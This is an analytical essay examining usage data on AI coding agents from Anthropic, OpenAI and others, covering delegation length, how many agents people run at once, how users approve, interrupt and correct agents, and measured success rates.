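Anthropic compares its 99.9th percentile running time, 42 minutes, with Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly 5 hours. It warns that the two are "not directly comparable", since the first is how long the agent runs and the second is how long the work would take a person, and it says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across them. Yet in the main text it takes the two together as a sign that people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

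The warning is right, and it undercuts the conclusion, because the whole gap could come from comparing a person's working time with an agent's running time. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that takes a person 5 hours in about 43 minutes, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Seven is a guess, since METR says only that agents are typically "several times faster".

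The billing change described earlier would take a person 6 hours, which is longer than Opus 4.5's 5-hour horizon, so the developer delegated a task that METR would expect the model to complete less than half the time. The agent did it in two turns of 28 and 12 minutes. Comparing the 28-minute turn with the horizon would wrongly suggest that she had given the model less than it could handle.

The median turn of 45 seconds is also weak evidence that people delegate less than agents can handle. It reflects what people usually need, which is often a small fix or an explanation, while a time horizon describes roughly the hardest work a model can do. Better evidence would come from large jobs that people did by hand or cut into small pieces, although the agent could have done them whole, but turn lengths can't show how many such jobs there are.

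The Codex study, like METR's horizon, measures tasks by how long they would take a person, and on this measure people look less cautious. In May, about a quarter of the sampled individual users asked for something that gpt-5-mini estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Many of these requests may have failed, but the users were willing to try delegating long tasks.

#### Results inside Anthropic

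Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The success rate is based on Claude's own judgments of how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

This is the most relevant of Anthropic's three pieces of evidence, because it concerns what happens when people leave the agent alone. But the models and the product also improved during those months. Employees may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, in which case they were already giving it about as much independence as it could handle. To find out whether they could have intervened even less, Anthropic would have to ask a random half of them to do so while everyone used the same model, and compare the results.

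#### What agents manage on real tasks

The argument also assumes that agents do about as well on everyday work as on METR's tasks, but recent company data suggest they do worse. Naam looked at figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their agents succeed at real tasks within the companies. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agent's tools. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly 9 and 6 hours.

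Part of that gap comes from whose working speed is used to measure a task's length. Naam notes that an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast as the people in METR's tests, so one of METR's 5-hour tasks might count as half an hour at OpenAI. Work at an AI company may also be unusually hard. An 80% success rate is a strict standard for someone who can immediately see whether the agent has failed, but a lenient one for someone who would need an afternoon to find the mistake.

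An agent several times faster than a person would finish a 16-minute task in two to five minutes, which is longer than most turns in the logs but shorter than the longest 10%. If Naam's figures are roughly right, many people who keep their requests short are already asking for about as much as the agent can reliably do. Agents could probably still work alone for longer than people let them, especially with new users and on work that is easy to check, but the gap is far smaller than a comparison of 42 minutes with 5 hours suggests.

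## Concurrency: how many agents one person runs at once

In the week before 11 June 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. At OpenAI, nearly 90% of users had at least two working at once, and more than a quarter had at least five. These figures are based on the most agents each person had working at once that week, not the number they usually ran.

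### Peak, average and open threads

Johnston and colleagues count two agents as concurrent when their turns are in different threads and overlap for more than 30 seconds. A user's *peak concurrency* is the most concurrent agents they had at any point in the week.

*Average concurrency* is total running time divided by the length of the period. Suppose a developer runs agents for 10 hours of a 40-hour week, one at a time except for six minutes when she runs five. Her average is 0.26, although her peak is five. In OpenAI's own data, the median employee's 2.5 hours of running time is an average of about 0.3 agents over an eight-hour day, but the median peak for the week was at least two.

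A thread counts toward the peak only while its agent is working on a turn. Sessions in *TraceLab* stayed open far longer than their agents worked, so counting open sessions would make people who rarely close windows look like heavy parallel users.

Agents that stop mid-turn to wait for permission are harder to classify. The Codex study counts the shorter waits as running time, but its definition of concurrency has no rule for them. If they count toward concurrency, a developer who starts a second agent because the first is waiting for her approval has a peak concurrency of two, though only one agent is working.

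### One week of Codex use

| Group | Never overlapped | Overlapped at least once | Peaked at five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | 63.9% | 36.1% | – |
| Organizational users | 67.4% | 32.6% | – |
| OpenAI workers | 10.7% | 89.3% | 28.6% |

Outside OpenAI, most people who ran agents concurrently ran at most two at once. More than 10% of all users ran three or more at once, which is at least half a million people out of over 5 million weekly users.

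The first column includes people who sent Codex only one request that week and so could not have had overlapping requests. The share with overlapping requests must be higher among regular users, and part of the gap between OpenAI and everyone else exists because OpenAI's workers use Codex much more often.

Johnston and colleagues publish this distribution for only one week. They write in the abstract that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at some point "each week", but without figures for an earlier week, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that share is growing.

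### Claude Code: most people peak at one or two

Jellyfish Research measured concurrency in about 19 million rows of Claude Code activity from a 30-day period. It treated each session as one agent and counted how many of a user's sessions were active in the same time interval. By this measure, 84% of users peaked at one or two agents, 11.4% at three and 4.7% at four or more.

The 84% combines people who peaked at one agent with people who peaked at two, so it can't be compared with the two-thirds of Codex users who never ran overlapping agents. A better comparison is the share who reached three or more, which is about 16% in Claude Code and more than 10% in Codex. But a user's peak can rise, and never falls, as the window gets longer. If a fresh random 10% of users reached three agents every week, about 36% would do so within 30 days. If the same people did it every week, the figure would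 stay at 10%. Jellyfish's 16% lies between these extremes, so the two sources are compatible, though a fairly wide range of other results would also have been compatible.

The definitions differ too. If Jellyfish's intervals are a minute long, as its other measures suggest, someone who switches back and forth between two sessions could be counted as running both at once, even if the agents never worked simultaneously for 30 seconds. Jellyfish doesn't report the number of users or the dates its data covers. Still, both sources suggest that only a minority of users run three or more agents at once.

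Even people who sometimes run many agents at once spend little of their active time doing so. In the Jellyfish data, only 6.1% of more than 7 million active minutes involved several agents. Users who had run four or more at once still spent over 80% of their active time with one agent, 13.8% with two and 3.9% with four or more.

Jellyfish also concludes that people who run several agents are more productive per hour. The median user who ran four or more agents at once at their peak made 69.5 commits in the month, while the median user who never ran more than one made none. However, the median single-agent user had Claude Code active for only 0.7 hours, compared with 32.5 hours for the median user in the four-or-more group. People who use the tool that briefly have little chance to overlap sessions or finish anything, so a fair comparison would match people by hours of use.

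Jellyfish reports that people typically run two agents in parallel at 58.1% of companies, while 39.4% of companies are at an earlier stage and 2.5% run a "fleet". Its appendix defines two fleet tiers, divided at a median peak of six agents, but the published shares include only one fleet figure and add up to 100%. The 2.5% could therefore refer to companies above six agents or to all those above three. Even the fleet companies had several agents running for only 14% of their active time.

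### Longer turns create overlap by themselves

People can run more agents at once without sending more requests, because each agent may simply take longer. A basic result of queueing theory, known as Little's law, gives the relation:

average concurrency = requests per hour × hours per turn

A developer who sends three requests an hour, each running for 45 seconds, has an average of 3 × 45/3600, or about 0.04, agents running. If each request runs for 20 minutes, the average is 3 × 20/60, or 1.

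An average of 1 doesn't reveal whether any turns overlapped. If she waits for each turn to end and immediately starts the next, one agent runs continuously and her peak is also one. If she sends requests at random times without waiting, the number of agents running at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these results for three requests an hour:

| Length of each turn | Average concurrency | Time with two or more agents running |
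|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.04 | 0.07% |
| 5 minutes | 0.25 | 2.6% |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 26% |
| 1 hour | 3 | 80% |

The last column is only a guide, because nobody sends requests completely at random. It still shows that a developer's tasks could go from almost never overlapping to overlapping for a quarter of the day without any change in how often she sends requests.

People also start extra sessions because they are waiting for an agent to finish. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 Microsoft researchers and developers who regularly run several sessions, and found that idle time consistently led them to start another. A person has enough time to set up another job during a 20-minute turn, but little time to do so during a 45-second one.

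The Codex study's figures on running time and concurrency partly measure the same thing, because a person's hours of agent running time in a day, divided by 24, equal her average concurrency for that day. To find out whether people are choosing to work in parallel more often, OpenAI would have to compare users who send similar numbers of requests with similar turn lengths.

### Hard cases for the count

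Peak concurrency doesn't measure how long agents run at the same time. A user whose only overlap all week lasts 31 seconds, because she opened a new thread just before the previous one finished, has a peak of two, the same as a colleague who keeps two agents busy all day. The 30-second rule can also miss deliberate parallel work, since someone who sends five 25-second requests at once has a peak of one.

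It is also unclear how Johnston and colleagues count concurrent agents. They write that they calculate "the number of overlapping turns" in different threads. If one agent runs for three hours while the user completes five short jobs, one after another in separate threads, the long turn overlaps with all five. A count of overlapping turns would then give six, although no more than two agents run at once. The study's chart refers to the peak number of concurrent agents, so the study would probably count two.

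#### Helper agents

A single agent may divide its job among twenty helpers. The person's peak could then be one, because she wrote one request in one thread, or 21 if the helpers are logged as separate threads under her name. The Codex definition doesn't mention helpers. If they count, a single request could put a worker among the 28.6% with five or more agents. Jellyfish's figure would be one, because it doesn't detect helpers inside a session.

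Which count is more useful depends on the purpose, because OpenAI needs computing power for all 21 agents, while the user reads and replies to only one. Helpers also don't guarantee a better result. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares concurrent and sequential work in 2,124 runs by three coding agents on five sets of test tasks. Allowing helpers raised token use, but the effect on success varied with the tool and the task.

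Some people put an agent in charge of separate sessions instead. In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) describes building a software project with seven agents in parallel sessions. The agents exchanged messages, and a head agent coordinated the work. The project took 78 hours, and he worked for 20 to 24 of them. His peak concurrency would be about seven if measured by threads, but close to one if measured by the conversations he had to follow.

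*Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) gives a team's own figures for a similar arrangement. In the first week of November, turns that began with a message from another agent made up 57% of the team's Claude use, measured in weighted tokens, while turns started by a person made up about 20%. A log that credits every turn to the account holder would make a few people look very busy, even though most of that use came from agents prompting one another.

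#### Three attempts at one task

A developer may give the same task to three agents and keep the best answer. Her peak concurrency is three, though she has delegated only one piece of work and will throw away at least two of the results. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* identifies making several attempts and choosing among them as one of three ways in which concurrency helped. The other two were splitting up complementary work and having one agent independently check another's.

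The benefit of running several agents on the same task depends on whether they fail at random or fail every time on certain tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time, three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one success. But in METR's tests of GPT-5, only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon had mixed results, and the rest split evenly between constant success and constant failure. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time overall, and three attempts raise that to 62.5%. The developer must also be able to recognize which attempt succeeded.

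#### Agents from different companies

The most agents a person runs at once is probably somewhat higher than either company's logs show, because each company logs only its own agents. A programmer with Codex working in one window and Claude Code in another has a peak of one in each company's data. In a survey of 203 developers in August and September, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 91.1% used at least two AI coding tools. The sample wasn't representative, the list of tools included ordinary chatbots, and using two tools doesn't mean using both at once.

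### What keeps people from running more agents

#### Attention

Suppose each turn needs *a* minutes of a person's attention, for writing the request and checking the result, and the agent then runs for *W* minutes by itself. The largest number of agents she can keep busy is:

(*W* + *a*) / *a*

In the billing example, the two turns averaged 20 minutes of running time and 7.5 minutes of attention. The limit is 27.5 / 7.5, or about 3.7, so the developer could run three such agents with little time to spare. If a turn runs for 45 seconds and needs a minute of attention, the limit is 1.75, and a second agent would often sit idle. Most turns are short, so many people may have no reason to run a second agent, even if they are good at dividing their attention.

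Jellyfish's main explanation, that users hit an "attention barrier" beyond two agents, is uncertain. Its evidence is that even users who sometimes run many agents at once spend most of their time running one. But if most of their turns last about a minute, the same pattern would appear among people who could keep track of more agents.

The interviews by Long and colleagues are more direct evidence. Most of the 14 participants worked with two to four sessions at once, and three was the most common number. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who described sending small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents added work. Participants found sessions that had been stuck for some time on an unanswered question, and one person couldn't remember what they had asked another session to do.

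Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run together, records what each agent does and flags agents that need an answer. Sixteen developers worked on six small tasks for up to 20 minutes with the tool, and on six similar tasks without it. The peak number of agents running at once averaged 3.25 with the tool and 2.31 without it, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool.

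Since each developer worked both ways, the limit can't have come from the agents' abilities alone. Better tracking probably freed some of the developers' attention. But the tool also proposed how many agents to use, so developers may have run more agents partly because they followed its plan. The tasks also limited concurrency. Two required changes to the same file and another two depended on each other, so only about four agents could usefully work at once, close to the average of 3.25.

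#### Review

Participants in that trial didn't have to review code or merge changes, so the 63% gain doesn't account for that work, which grows with each extra agent. Even a single agent writes too fast for a person to read everything. Long and colleagues put average reading speed at about 5.3 tokens per second, and the agents in *TraceLab* wrote at least six times as fast. Most people don't need to read every token, but 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code. About 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

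If checking takes longer than delegating, a fifth agent adds unreviewed changes rather than finished work. The trial's results fit this concern, since developers felt more efficient with the tool but didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them.

#### Conflicting edits

In the billing example, one agent replaces the currency library. If a second agent adds a new invoice format at the same time, both may edit the same functions, and the second may build on code that the first is about to remove. Fourteen of the 16 developers in the trial had already run into overlapping or conflicting edits in their own work. One interviewee found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

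People avoid conflicts between agents by choosing work that doesn't overlap. Eleven of the 14 interviewees split their code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output, for example by giving each agent a separate copy of the project's files. Two ran agents in parallel only on entirely different projects. Separate copies just postpone some conflicts, because someone still has to combine the results. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* lists shared files and merging among the main types of failure for helper agents. The number of agents a person can use at once therefore depends partly on how many independent pieces the work has.

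#### Cost

Each additional agent uses tokens, and many people have a fixed allowance. Running three agents uses it up about three times as fast as running one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% of developers often hit a usage limit before finishing a task. Coordination between agents also uses tokens. In SoluTerminal's week, when a turn began with another agent's message, the model typically had to process about 500,000 tokens of earlier context as well as the message.

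OpenAI's workers have no such limits, which is probably one reason so many of them run five or more agents. They also differ from other users in many other ways.

### Are users becoming managers of agent teams?

Johnston and colleagues describe concurrent use at OpenAI as people overseeing "a team of agents". By contrast, they say most outside users still do most of the work themselves. Anthropic similarly predicted that in 2026 single agents would become coordinated teams, and engineers would increasingly direct them rather than write the code.

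The contrast with outside users doesn't follow from the concurrency data, because the number of agents a person runs at once doesn't measure how much work they delegate. Someone who runs one agent at a time may have delegated nearly all their coding, and one agent doing a six-hour migration takes on more work than five agents correcting spelling.

A high peak doesn't show that someone is managing a team of agents, either, because it doesn't measure how long the agents ran together or whether their tasks were related. Five unrelated requests running at once produce the same peak as one project split into five parts. The median OpenAI employee averaged only about 0.3 running agents over a working day, so even there, most people can't be running a team all day.

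The interviews give the idea more support. Participants estimated that 45.3% of their coding involved several sessions, and much of what they described resembles a manager's work, such as dividing up a project, briefing each agent and deciding which one needs help next. But Long and colleagues recruited people with extensive experience working this way. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, 68% preferred predictable single-agent setups to more complex multi-agent ones. The survey result reflects preference rather than recorded use, but it fits the low peaks in both companies' logs.

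*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from supervisory control, a theory of how people oversee automated systems, which may fit better than the comparison to a manager. The interviewees spent much of their time watching for agents that had stopped, answering their questions and redirecting them. If a head agent takes over this work, as in Zehentleitner's project, a person could have more agents running while directing fewer of them.

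Showing that users are *becoming* managers also requires evidence of change, and neither source has published peak concurrency for more than one period. The closest evidence is that daily running time at OpenAI's 99th percentile grew between April and June, equivalent to a rise from an average of about 1.6 agents running around the clock to 3. This is good evidence that the heaviest users were running more agents at once, but we can infer little from it about the other 99% of OpenAI's workers or anyone outside the company.

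## Supervision: what people decide and what they leave to the agent

A developer who delegates the billing change still makes some of the decisions. She chooses the goal of replacing the old currency library and keeping the tests passing. She or the agent chooses the method, such as converting every file at once or running both libraries side by side for a week. While the agent works, she can approve each command or let the agent run them all without approval. Afterwards she checks the result and finds the rounding error. People can hand over any of these parts and keep the rest, so two users who make the same requests and whose agents run for the same time may have delegated very different amounts.

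### Goals and methods

In its June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution covers which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

A classifier produces these figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a session, lists the meaningful decisions, sorts them into planning and execution, and credits each one to the user or to Claude. For the billing change, its list might look like this:

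| Decision | Kind | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the currency library | Planning | User |
| Leave old invoices unchanged | Planning | User |
| Convert all files in one pass | Planning | Claude |
| Stop when the tests pass | Planning | User |
| Round to the nearest cent | Execution | User |
| Which functions to rewrite | Execution | Claude |
| How to structure the new code | Execution | Claude |
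| Which tests to run first | Execution | Claude |
| Which commands to use | Execution | Claude |

The user's share is 75% for planning and 20% for execution. Anthropic averages such shares over sessions.

The shares depend on which decisions the classifier counts as meaningful. If it also listed five small choices by Claude, such as variable names, the developer's execution share would fall from 20% to 10% for the same session. The shares also weight every decision equally, though leaving old invoices alone may matter more to the company than all five execution decisions together. When Claude proposes a plan and the user answers "yes", the transcript doesn't show whether she thought about it or just wanted to continue.

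Anthropic checked some of its other labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier labeled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. It could not check the decision labels this way because no automatic record shows who made a decision, and it says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. The exact figures of 70% and 20% are therefore uncertain. The contrast between them is more reliable, but it follows partly from how the product works. A session normally starts with a person saying what they want, and anyone who wanted to choose every line of code would have little reason to use an agent.

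### How much follows from one prompt

A typical session has about four turns, and each prompt leads to an average of about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In about 2% of sessions the average is over 100 actions per prompt, and in about one in 2,300 sessions it is over 500.

Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. This doesn't mean that giving up control makes an agent do more, because a small fix needs few actions and is also the kind of job a person can specify completely.

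Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Prompts from experts set off more than twice as many actions as prompts from novices, but much of that difference disappears in Anthropic's comparison of similar sessions:

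| Per prompt | Novice | Expert | Expert ÷ novice | Expert ÷ novice, similar sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude | about 5 | about 12 | 2.4 | about 1.4 |
| Words of output | about 600 | about 3,200 | 5.3 | about 1.6 |

The last column follows from Anthropic's estimate that each step up the scale brings 9% more actions and 13% more output, after controlling for the kind of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Four steps therefore multiply actions by about 1.41 (1.09⁴) and output by about 1.63 (1.13⁴). The adjustment may overcorrect and understate the effect of expertise, because expertise also helps people take on more valuable tasks.

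The rating isn't independent of the number of actions either. It takes into account how precisely users give directions and what they ask Claude to verify. A prompt with a precise goal and a list of checks will lead to more actions no matter who sends it. Part of the gap may therefore come from detailed prompts, which novices could learn to write.

### From typing code to giving instructions

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary on Cursor's own site, reports that about 61% of the requests that opened a conversation asked the agent to write code. Most of the others asked for an explanation or a plan. More experienced developers were more likely to plan before generating code. According to the software-engineering site LeadDev, Sarkar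 sees this as a sign that agents may shift the work from "the syntactic activity of typing code" to instructing them.

The requests show that people hand over a lot of typing, but comparing senior and junior developers doesn't show whether this has changed over time. The September 2026 edition of *SWE-chat* has more direct evidence of change. *SWE-chat* defines "vibe coding" as sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. The share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. The number of projects in the dataset more than tripled between April and September, so newcomers with different habits could account for some of the rise.

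A person may still direct an agent closely even when it writes all the code. The most common type of user in *SWE-chat*, including in its vibe-coding sessions, is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99. The share of code an agent writes is therefore a poor measure of how much control its user has given up.

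### Skills: deciding the method in advance

A *skill* is a set of reusable instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts or reference files. For the billing change, a company might have a migration skill with instructions to convert one module at a time, run the full test suite after each and never edit old invoices. The developer then needs to write only one line to give the agent a page of directions.

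Johnston and colleagues report that 5.4% of active Codex users used a skill at least once in the week ending 1 March 2026, and 26.6% did in the week ending 11 June. The June share was 25.7% among individual users, 30.4% among organizational users and 96.2% at OpenAI. *SWE-chat* reports skill use in 28% of individual Claude Code sessions.

These shares include several kinds of skill, some of which involve little planning by the user. Codex comes with preinstalled skills, such as image generation, and OpenAI distributes others, such as skills for handling PDF files. Plugins bundle skills with connections to other software. Only custom skills necessarily contain instructions that OpenAI didn't supply, such as a team's standards for reports. Johnston and colleagues write that the growth came especially from plugins and custom skills, and that organizations use both much more than individuals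 do. OpenAI was also releasing new plugins during this period, so some of the growth probably came from the wider choice of skills.

Custom skills fit the idea that people are handing over more with each request, but they also make Anthropic's decision shares harder to interpret. If the migration skill includes an instruction to convert one module at a time, a person made that decision, possibly a colleague months earlier. A classifier given the developer's one-line prompt and the agent's work could easily attribute it to the agent. The measured share of human decisions could then fall as teams write more of their decisions into skills.

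### Approving actions, or interrupting them

When Anthropic published its February study, Claude Code asked for permission before it acted unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

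Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

Later figures suggest that approving each action isn't very close supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic thinks many people click through without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They seem to examine the choice of method far more closely than individual steps, which fits the larger share of planning decisions they make. *SWE-chat* shows the same pattern in interruptions. The agent's last action was presenting a finished plan in 14.7% of interrupted turns, but only 0.1%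 of all actions are of this kind. Some of these interruptions may be rejected plans that the log records as interruptions.

If a turn includes five permission requests and each has an independent 3% chance of rejection, the user rejects at least one request in 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). This is higher than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt. A new user who approves actions one by one may therefore overrule the agent more often than an experienced user does, even though she interrupts it less often.

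Automatic approval is now much weaker evidence that users trust the agent, because it is the default on several plans. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on those plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Many people had already stopped approving actions by June, when a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

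### Is it active monitoring?

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, but it lists other possible causes in a footnote. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users toward approving each action. The settings also matter for the other trend, since someone who always meant to let the agent run without approving each action may need a few weeks to find the option.

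The people who stay with the tool may also differ from those who leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. This is a serious possibility because the sample includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, and few new users work at that rate. Anthropic could settle the question by following the same heavy users from their first session.

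A rough calculation shows whether the switch to automatic approval could explain the extra interruptions by itself. Let *a* be the percentage of turns that people interrupt in automatically approved sessions and *m* the percentage in all other sessions, and assume that neither changes with experience and that both kinds of session have equally many turns:

- new users: 0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5
- experienced users: 0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9

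The solution is *a* = 21 and *m* = 1, so people would have to interrupt automatically approved turns 21 times as often as the others. That difference seems far too large, so something else probably changed too, such as the tasks, the length of the turns or how closely people watched. Longer turns alone would be enough to explain why experienced users interrupt more often per turn. If their turns contained 1.8 times as many actions as new users' turns, both groups would have the same number of interruptions per action.

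Users also interrupt for many reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 14%, they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about the requirements.

Active monitoring is still a plausible explanation for part of the rise. But the log records a single interruption whether the developer was following every command or came back after a break and found the agent working in the wrong folder. The delay between the agent's mistake and the interruption would help distinguish these cases.

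Anthropic's data on agents that customers build themselves also suggest that people supervise complex work less closely. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the difference needn't mean that people trust agents more with difficult work.

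### When the agent stops to ask

The agent can also return a decision to the user by asking for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

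Claude classified its own reasons for stopping. In 35% of cases, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which returns a planning decision to the user. In another 13%, it stopped to clarify a vague request. In 12%, it requested passwords or other access, which an agent may need even when it is certain about the task.

In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, while Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3%, the opposite of the balance Anthropic found. *SWE-chat* calls this difference surprising. One possible explanation is that it counted only questions the agent asked through a special tool, since its example of a clarification is a question of this kind. The dataset contains 8,601 uses of that tool and about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 uses per 100 prompts, which is close to the published rate. Such a count would miss questions the agent asked in ordinary text at the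 end of its turn, such as "Should I also update the old invoices?" The users also differ, and people working on their own open-source projects may give clearer instructions than employees working on somebody else's code.

### Checking and correcting the result

People correct agents far more often after a turn than during it. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in Claude Code, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They either pushed back or interrupted the agent on about half of all prompts. In the billing example, the developer's second message, about the rounding error, would count as pushback.

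A correction can include information that the user left out of the original request, so the 46% figure isn't an error rate. But the sample skews toward successful work, which probably hides some of the worst failures, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool.

People also check the agent's work without messaging it. Before committing, they deleted about 30% of the lines that agents had written. They kept 65% of the agent's lines in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where both the person and the agent wrote code. The agent may have produced better work in the vibe-coding sessions, or users may have looked less closely.

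Security flaws give some support to the second explanation. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in commits where a person and an agent both wrote code. Yet users pushed back about equally often in the two kinds of session. They probably complained about problems they could see, such as a button that didn't work, and missed flaws that left the program running normally. The projects may also differ in how exposed they are to such flaws.

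RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of Sarkar's study of Cursor, reports that developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. That is a relative increase, so if the average developer accepted 50% of the agent's edits, one with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%. With autocompletion, an older kind of tool that suggests the next few lines, less experienced developers accepted more than more experienced ones.

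Schulz suggests that experienced developers may accept more because they use agents more skillfully, work on better-defined tasks or are more confident that they can judge the agent's code. They could also be less careful, but the study found no clear sign of that. After the agent became Cursor's default, 24 organizations with access to the tool merged 39% more code changes than expected from the trend at eight organizations without it, and the share they later reversed didn't change significantly. With so few organizations, the study could have missed a modest rise in reversals.

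### Human help on long tasks

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened at least once in over half of its researchers' successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months. These hours are estimates of how long the tasks would take a person, though Fortune (2026) took them for the agents' running time.

Longer tasks give people more occasions to step in, even if the agent is equally reliable throughout. If half of all 6-hour tasks involve an intervention, and interventions come at a constant average rate, that rate is ln 2 / 6 per hour, or about one intervention for every nine hours of human work. At that rate, about 6% of half-hour tasks would involve an intervention, as would 99% of tasks that take a 40-hour week. An agent that needs little help on ordinary requests could therefore be far from able to finish a week's work alone.

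OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often tasks failed despite human help. It implies that a sizeable minority of these long tasks succeeded without any help.

OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the agents' output tokens. The token share is weak evidence of who does the planning, because an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code for the project that replaces it.

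Interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic's employees, while more experienced outside users interrupt a larger share of turns. Both findings can be true because the employee figure comes from comparing different months, and the outside figures come from comparing people with different amounts of experience. Interventions per session can also fall because each prompt covers more of the job, so that a person gives three instructions instead of five.

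Neither company reports what its employees did when they intervened on these tasks. Supplying a missing password and rescuing a failed experiment may each count as one intervention, but only the rescue shows that the agent couldn't do the work.

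## From delegated hours to finished work

A person who asks an agent for eight hours of work hasn't necessarily saved eight hours. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The estimate is right, so the task would take this person about eight hours by hand.
- The agent completed the task, and nobody has to redo it.
- The person would otherwise have done the task by hand.
- Directing the agent and checking its work took little time.

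Averaged over many requests, the saving is roughly:

hours saved = *H* × *c* × *q* − *A*

*H* is the time the person would actually need to do the work by hand, *c* is the share of that work the agent's result replaces, and *q* is the share the person would otherwise have done. *A* is attention time, including any time colleagues spend reviewing. The formula assumes that agents complete necessary and optional work equally well.

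If *H* is 8 hours, *c* and *q* are both 1, and *A* is half an hour, the person saves 7.5 hours. If *c* and *q* are both one half, the same request saves 1.5 hours. Errors in the classifier's estimates affect only *H*.

### How often agents finish the job

Anthropic's June study of Claude Code measures success in two ways, both using a classifier that reads the session. The looser measure counts every session in which the user at least partly achieved their goal. The stricter one, *verified success*, requires full success and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

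| Sessions | User's rated expertise | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a clear goal | Novice | 15% | 77% |
| All with a clear goal | Intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Those that hit trouble | Novice | 4% | 60% |
| Those that hit trouble | Expert | 15% | 80–81% |

Anthropic adjusts these rates to compare sessions with similar kinds of work, value and subject. "Trouble" means verified evidence of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

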